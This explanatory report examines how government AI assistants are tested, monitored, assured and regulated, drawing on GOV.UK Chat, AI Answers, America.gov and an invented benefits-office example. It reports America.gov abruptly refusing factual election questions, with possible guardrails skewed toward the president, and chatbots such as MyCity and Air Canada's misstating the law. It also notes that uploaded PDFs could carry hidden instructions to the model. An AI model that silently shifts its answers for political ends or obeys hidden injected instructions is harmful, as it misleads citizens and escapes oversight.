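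AI Answers also accepts questions in many languages. In the first trial, 8.4% of questions were in 19 languages other than English and French, and accuracy for these was lower. After changes to translation and search, graders scored 94 answers in 22 such languages and found results similar to those for English and French. With only about four answers per language, a serious problem in one of them could have gone unnoticed. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat offers no translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

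Two smaller results would be useful to the benefits office. Some users never saw the assistant's clarifying questions because they didn't scroll down. When departments graded the answers, each found faults in its own web pages. The employment department, for example, found outdated instructions for submitting forms.

### Who changed America.gov?

America.gov opened on 29 September 2026. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration runs it (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok answer questions using about 29,000 government websites. Users can also speak their questions or upload PDF files (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). An uploaded file could contain hidden instructions to the model.

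On the assistant's first day, Associated Press reporters asked it about subjects on which President Trump disputes the official record. Their report, ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), quotes its reply that federal sources don't show fraud changing the outcome of the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began refusing such questions, calling them political. It also refused to say whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

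Reports differ on the timing of the change. An Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), dates it to the next day. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, reports that on the morning of 30 September the assistant refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. By late afternoon it was answering Lotz again.

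Nobody has established why the chatbot stopped answering. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) states in its headline that the White House made it stop, but according to the Agence France-Presse report, it is unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated". The General Services Administration did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the guardrails.

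David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The question may be on the edge of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers is down to chance. Gemini and Grok may handle it differently. The site can also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, which could explain why two people got different replies at the same time. But stored answers can't fully explain the refusals, because something had to produce the first one. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards the president's views.

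Outsiders could have narrowed this down by asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose a monitoring group had asked who won in 2020 twenty times each day, far enough apart to avoid stored answers. If the assistant had a constant 50% chance of refusing each time, the chance of it answering all twenty would be about one in a million. Twenty answers on Tuesday followed by twenty refusals on Wednesday would therefore show that something had changed, though not who changed it or why.

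With a published policy and a dated record of changes, people could judge whether the assistant's refusals followed the rules or protected the president. For each change to a prompt, filter or model, the record would give the date, the reason and the person who approved it. The agency could publish this without revealing the exact wording of its filters. A service for passports and benefits might reasonably decline political questions, but who won an election is also part of the official record. On 30 September, the assistant was still rejecting Trump's claim about record inflation, so if there was a new policy, it didn't cover every disputed subject.

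Unrecorded changes will matter more in 2027, when the government plans to let people apply for services such as Medicare through the site. A change could then affect what people learn about their health insurance. The executive order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, with exceptions such as tax filing.

The early news reports give no accuracy or answer rate for America.gov. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, an outside group, told reporters that in its initial analyses the answers were mostly evidence-based. Those analyses covered disputed political claims, so they don't show whether the assistant gives correct benefit deadlines.

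### What outsiders can check

| | GOV.UK Chat | AI Answers | America.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources used | About 100,000 pages of GOV.UK | Canadian government websites | About 29,000 federal websites |
| Architecture | Prebuilt index, search by meaning, weights for document types, Claude | Live search and download, GPT-4.1 | Gemini and Grok; no public details of the search |
| Testing published | Two pilots, with methods and sample sizes | Three trials, with some conflicting counts | None in early reports |
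| Reported accuracy | 90%, with an 88% answer rate | 94%, 95% and 96.7% | None in early reports |
| Guardrails | Personal-data check, input and output guardrails, sorting by intent | Personal-data blocking; few other details | Refuses some political questions; rules not public |
| Human hand-off | Planned | None described; links to next steps | None described; links to official pages |
| What outsiders can verify | Individual answers, but not the grades or the current model | Individual answers when they have access, but not the grades | Individual answers, but not the instructions or who changed them |

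None of the published accounts includes the questions, answers and grades an outsider would need to repeat an accuracy measurement. A government could release a random sample of 200 graded answers, with personal details removed. A specialist who spent five minutes on each answer could check the sample in about 17 hours and see whether the graders had passed answers like the one about childcare.

Without such a sample, outsiders can only test an assistant with their own questions, but this can still reveal serious faults. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The reporters needed only the public website and people who knew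 the law. The city left the chatbot online after the report. In January 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close it to save money.

Many people will ask a general chatbot the same questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark to test how well general models answer them. It contains about 22,000 questions and reference answers that researchers generated from GOV.UK pages. The 11 models they tested varied widely in accuracy, seldom declined to answer and tended to give long answers. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it gives no figures. Running GOV.UK Chat on CitizenQuery-UK would test that claim, although the generated questions are likely to be clearer than the ones people type.

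## Assurance cases and legal duties

Someone has to approve the benefits assistant before it can answer claimants on its own. The head of the service, auditors and judges can't read every test result and log. An assurance case is a written argument that they can follow and challenge.

An assurance case has three parts. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "97% of answers will be free of serious mistakes". Evidence is what people have measured or recorded. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. A good score on February's questions supports a claim about April's claimants only if they ask similar questions and the rules haven't changed. Britain has required offshore oil operators to produce assurance cases, called safety cases, since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

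### A case for the benefits assistant

The office claims in its draft that, from 1 March, the assistant can acceptably answer questions about work and housing support sent in English through the public website, without a caseworker reading each answer first. It also claims that at least 97% of the assistant's answers will contain no wrong or misleading statement about eligibility, an amount or a deadline. These claims apply to one listed version of the model, prompt, index and filters.

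The system could harm a claimant by giving a wrong answer, failing to answer, getting worse without anyone noticing, or exposing personal data. The assurance case therefore has a subclaim for each of these failures. All the figures are invented.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are accurate enough. | Two specialists graded answers to 1,000 random messages from February and found 18 with a wrong or misleading statement. Another 3,000 answers contained no error that could cost someone a home. | The true error rate could be as high as 2.8%, and one answer in 1,000 could still contain a severe error. |
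| People whom the assistant can't help reach a caseworker in time. | In a nine-week pilot, caseworkers answered 388 of 400 hand-offs before the claimant's deadline. | The full service will produce about 20 times as many hand-offs a week. |
| Staff will notice a decline and can stop the assistant. | In a drill, staff put last year's earnings limit into a copy of the index. The daily check of amounts found it the next morning, and staff blocked the subject within 15 minutes. | The drill used a fault that the check was designed to find. |
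| The assistant can't reveal or change case records. | It has no account on the case system, and testers failed to reach any records in two weeks of trying. | The logs still contain whatever claimants type. |

The specialists graded the answers against the office's own guidance, so if the guidance misstates the law, they would have passed answers that repeat the mistake. To test this, the office asks a legal aid lawyer to compare 300 of the passed answers with the statute, which takes her about 25 hours. She finds no errors, but with 300 answers the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Adding this to the earlier upper limit of 2.8% gives 3.8%, so the evidence supports a claim of 96% but not 97%. This total is cautious, since both rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits together. The office can lower its claim or pay for more checks.

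If the claim covers 3,000 of the week's messages, an error rate of 4% means 120 faulty answers a week. The head of the service has to decide whether that is acceptable, since the assurance case can't establish it. It would help her to find out first how often the office's telephone line gives wrong answers.

The case also has to list the changes that would void all or part of it. A new model or prompt voids the accuracy evidence until the office repeats the tests. A change in the earnings rules voids that evidence for questions that depend on those rules. Cutting the number of caseworkers affects only the subclaim about hand-offs. Giving the assistant access to case files would require a new case. Spanish questions need their own evidence because the claim doesn't cover them. Small edits are harder to handle, since staff may change pages every day and a case that lapsed after every edit would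 rarely be valid. The office could let the case stand after an edit if the new page passes its search tests and the assistant still correctly answers the questions that depend on it.

### Finding failures and keeping evidence current

The benefits office needs a way to find the failures that its assurance case should cover. In their September 2026 programme, Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method. For each way a system can fail, engineers record the likely causes, the signs that would reveal the failure and the controls that would prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues apply the method at four levels, illustrated here with examples from the benefits office.

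| Level | Example of a failure | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The search step returns an expired leaflet. | An amount in the draft differs from the specialists' table. | Remove expired rules from ordinary searches. |
| Operational loop (how the system checks, retries and stops) | The assistant keeps rewording a search that can't succeed and hands over too late. | Conversations with many searches and no answer. | Limit retries, then offer a caseworker. |
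| Agentic conduct (whether actions stay within what the system may do) | The caseworkers' version opens a file unrelated to the case. | A request for a different case number. | Software outside the model refuses the request. |
| Network and governance | Caseworkers check the assistant's answers in the same faulty index. | Staff and assistant make the same mistake. | Give staff a separate copy of the current rules. |

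One incident can involve failures at several levels. Pan and colleagues class Deloitte Australia's invented references as mainly a component failure, but the lack of a named person to check the sources was also a governance failure.

Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. It states the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measures, test data, monitoring, and limits. Its evidence expires when the model, documents, or tools change. Engineers check each repair by comparing failure rates before and after it.

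Pan and colleagues' worked example uses 479 occasions when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that their rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, which could be chance once the analysis allows for large variation between months. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reported progress. Raw counts can also mislead a benefits office if it compares 40 complaints this month with 20 last month without checking how many people used the assistant.

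The example also shows that counting exits from autonomous mode is a convenient but limited measure. These exits aren't crashes, and the count misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupted, much as complaints miss errors that claimants accept as correct. Pan and colleagues have no comparable field data for systems built on language models. They describe controls on information, memory and actions as sound practice, but say nobody has yet measured how these controls affect reliability in use.

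Little research addresses how to keep evidence valid. Of the 262 papers on validating AI agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 were mainly about how agents behave and only 14 about whether validation still holds as systems and conditions change. Regulators of medical devices already expect traceable evidence and control of changes throughout a product's life, but the methods for producing that evidence are scattered across several fields. Mirto and colleagues counted papers without judging their quality, so their review doesn't show which methods succeed. They want future work to cover both monitoring during use and audit-ready records.

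The benefits office can link each monitoring alarm to a subclaim in the assurance case. If the control chart signals a rise in errors on 10 May, the case should show from that day that its accuracy subclaim is in doubt, who is investigating and whether the assistant is still answering. Otherwise an auditor may read an argument that was sound in March but no longer matches the service the monitoring team sees.

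### How a case can mislead

People can write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Its writers assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and they left unresolved more than 40% of the hazards they had listed. Nancy Leveson argues more generally that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

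The usual reply is to have someone independent challenge the case. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires US federal agencies to do this for some AI systems. A reviewer who took no part in development examines the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk receives the comments and signs. But the reviewer works for the same agency and may hesitate to stop a project that its leaders want. The county could also pay a welfare rights charity to spend a week examining its case, and publish the charity's objections.

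Writing down doubts also helps, as the office does in the last column of its table. The doubts give the challenger somewhere to start, and an empty column looks suspicious. The case should also record the pass marks the office set before the pilot. If the office had chosen 96% only after seeing the results, a reader couldn't tell whether 96% was good enough for claimants or merely what the assistant achieved.

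Another objection is that pilot results may not carry over to the full service. A pilot with 5% of users produces about 45 hand-offs a week, while the full service would produce about 890, so caseworkers who kept up in the pilot could soon fall behind. Early users may also be more confident with computers than later ones. The office can treat the pilot's figures as predictions and compare them with graded answers and waiting times at each stage of the release. If the results no longer match the predictions, the assurance case has failed and the expansion should stop.

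Suppliers may also withhold evidence needed for an assurance case. The office can't see how its supplier trained the model, and the supplier's terms may forbid benchmarking. M-25-21 still requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test the system by other means, such as querying the service and observing its answers, or giving the supplier test data and receiving the results. Querying the service is better because a supplier that runs the test itself could tune the system to the questions.

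Contracts can supply some of the rest. Besides a fixed model version, notice of changes and permission to run its own tests, the office should ask for the right to publish the results and for prompt reports of incidents. If the supplier refuses, the office has to record the gap as a doubt in the assurance case. Some doubts don't matter much, since the office can measure how often the model states the wrong deadline without knowing how the supplier trained it. But unless the office knows when the supplier changes the model, it can't tell whether that measurement still applies.

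Even a well-tested assistant may not be reliable enough for the most serious uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems have generally become more reliable, but that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical domains require. Retrieval and better training make failures less likely but don't eliminate them. Some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

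That finding dates from February 2026, and models have improved since. But even the best models in Kelly and colleagues' November test scored well below their single-try accuracy when they had to answer correctly on every try. An assurance case for a sensitive service should therefore depend as much on limiting harm as on accuracy. The public assistant has no access to the payment system, so showing that it can't stop a payment is much easier than showing that it will never misstate a rule.

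### Which rules cover an assistant that only gives information?

Several governments require some of this evidence. The rules below don't bind American counties, but they show what a national office would have to do. Most depend on whether an AI system influences an official decision, and an assistant that only explains rules to the public often doesn't influence one.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Dates | Does it cover an information-only assistant? |
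|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21, practices for high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Issued 3 April 2025; agencies had a year to document the practices | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems and organisations that use them | From 2 December 2027 for benefits systems | Probably not, if it doesn't assess individuals |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Mainly providers of AI systems | From 2 August 2026 | Yes |
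| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | Mandatory for departments since 2024 | Yes, if the public uses it directly |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | In force since April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020 | Usually not |

### The United States

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The Office of Management and Budget presumes that this includes AI used to decide who gets or keeps critical federal benefits. An agency that thinks a system in a presumed category isn't high-impact has to document why.

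Agencies must test high-impact systems before release, assess their impact, monitor their performance, train operators, provide human oversight, offer human review or appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had to document these practices by 3 April 2026, and they must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

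A federal version of the benefits assistant would probably fall outside these requirements as long as it only explained published rules, because the claimant, not the agency, acts on its answers. It could become high-impact if officials began to rely on its answers when deciding claims. This would be true even if an official approved each decision, because a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

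Pilots are exempt from the required practices if they are limited in size and length and the chief AI officer certifies them. People must still be able to opt in and out where possible, and agencies should apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to test systems, but a claimant can lose as much money from a wrong answer in a pilot as from one after full deployment. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so the claimant couldn't rely on it to seek compensation.

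It does contain a useful test for deciding when evidence is out of date. A modification is significant if it changes the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would mislead people. The benefits office could adopt this test in its assurance case. Correcting a typo would leave the existing evidence valid, but a new model would have to be tested to see whether the old results still applied.

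### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists these requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

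*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life, but it sets no percentage. Providers will therefore need to argue that their level is appropriate, which is much of what an assurance case does. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Providers and the organisations that use a system must both monitor it after release.

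These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, which includes benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements apply to providers of benefits systems.

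A high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An authority could therefore run an unchanged eligibility tool for more than two and a half years after the rules take effect before it has to comply. Suppliers often retire models, so it could matter a great deal whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change.

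The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that help classify the county's two assistants. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk because it influences the decision, even though the case handler remains responsible. A chatbot that only gives the case handler existing facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the case handler must review them. The caseworkers' assistant would probably be high-risk once it applied the earnings rules to a named claimant's case.

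The Commission's benefits examples don't include a chatbot that gives the public information. The closest example is in credit scoring, where a tool that explains an application form, or even shows applicants how their answers could affect their chance of approval, is not high-risk as long as it isn't part of the formal credit assessment. By analogy, the public assistant is probably not high-risk when it explains how earnings affect housing support. It would probably be high-risk if it collected a claimant's income, calculated her entitlement and passed the result to the office.

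The classification isn't settled. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 with no timetable for adopting them, and even the final version won't be binding. The Commission also says its examples aren't exhaustive. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't change whether a system's intended purpose makes it high-risk under the draft. Adding a reviewer to a tool that recommends who gets a benefit, for example, wouldn't exempt it. The exemption for the fact-finding chatbot is consistent with this because it also depends on the narrowness of the task.

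Providers of an information-only assistant still have some transparency duties under the Act, although these don't make its answers more accurate. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt, another law firm, points out. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the system generates text, they must also mark that text as AI-generated in a form that software can read, with some exceptions. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking text.

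### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers both tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact with the public directly. The second category includes assistants that only give information, which is why GOV.UK Chat has a published record. The standard is government policy rather than a statute. Under it, departments should explain what a tool does, why they use it, what data it uses, who is responsible, and how they manage risks and oversight.

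The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require anyone outside the department to check the record. A record can also go out of date, as GOV.UK Chat's did. It is most useful as a starting point for questions, because a reader who learns which model a service uses and who owns it can then ask the owner for the test results.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for explanation, human involvement and review by outside experts. Departments must also test for bias and errors, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

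An assistant that explains how to apply for a benefit doesn't decide the application, so the directive usually won't cover it. The directive would cover an assistant that scored applications for an official to approve, even though the official made the final decision. This distinction makes sense for protecting people from unfair decisions, but the directive's rights to an explanation and an appeal can't help someone who didn't apply because the assistant gave them a wrong answer.

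### NIST's framework and ISO certification

An office outside these rules can still use voluntary frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. An organisation governs by assigning responsibility, maps where and how people will use the system, measures its performance and risks, and manages what it finds. In mapping, the benefits office would learn that claimants often write from a phone on the day of a deadline. It would then include short, hurried messages in its measurements, and might manage the risk by putting the deadline in the first line of an answer. The framework doesn't specify how accurate the assistant has to be.

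In 2026, NIST published a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon, which gives more detail on evaluation and may still change. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. As Pan and colleagues describe the framework, evaluators state their objectives, build tests for the particular setting, take the measurements and then question the resulting evidence. The last step is easy to skip when the score is good, but in the office's case, it is when someone notices that the graders and the assistant relied on the same guidance.

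Suppliers may instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. Auditors check that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The certificate shows that the organisation's management system met the standard at the time of the audit, but it doesn't show that a particular assistant gives correct answers.

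A buyer should therefore read the certificate's scope. It may cover the department that develops the model but not the customer service built on it, and it almost certainly won't cover the county's own index and caseworkers. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks, and the supplier may replace the model several times in that period. In an assurance case, the certificate can support a subclaim that the supplier handles incidents in an organised way, but the accuracy subclaim still needs graded answers as evidence.

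### Who pays for a wrong answer

An operator can be responsible for its chatbot's statements even where no AI law applies. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and was refused.

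In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided on 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had suggested that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct information, but the tribunal found that this didn't excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

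The Moffatt decision concerns the kind of assistant that most AI rules leave out. The chatbot gave Moffatt wrong instructions for making a claim, but it didn't decide the claim. The decision suggests that citations alone may not protect an office from liability, although a prominent warning to check every answer might change the result. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

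People who rely on wrong advice from a government may do worse than Moffatt did against an airline. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder with a disability pension had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him a rule that Congress had already changed. He worked extra hours as a school bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice from an official couldn't entitle him to money that the statute didn't allow.

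The same thing could happen to a claimant who follows an old earnings limit from the benefits assistant, though state law may treat a county differently. The office can reduce the harm by deciding before launch that, where the law permits, nobody will pay a penalty for following the assistant's answer. It would also need to let claimants save a dated copy of each answer, because the office may delete its own record before a dispute begins.
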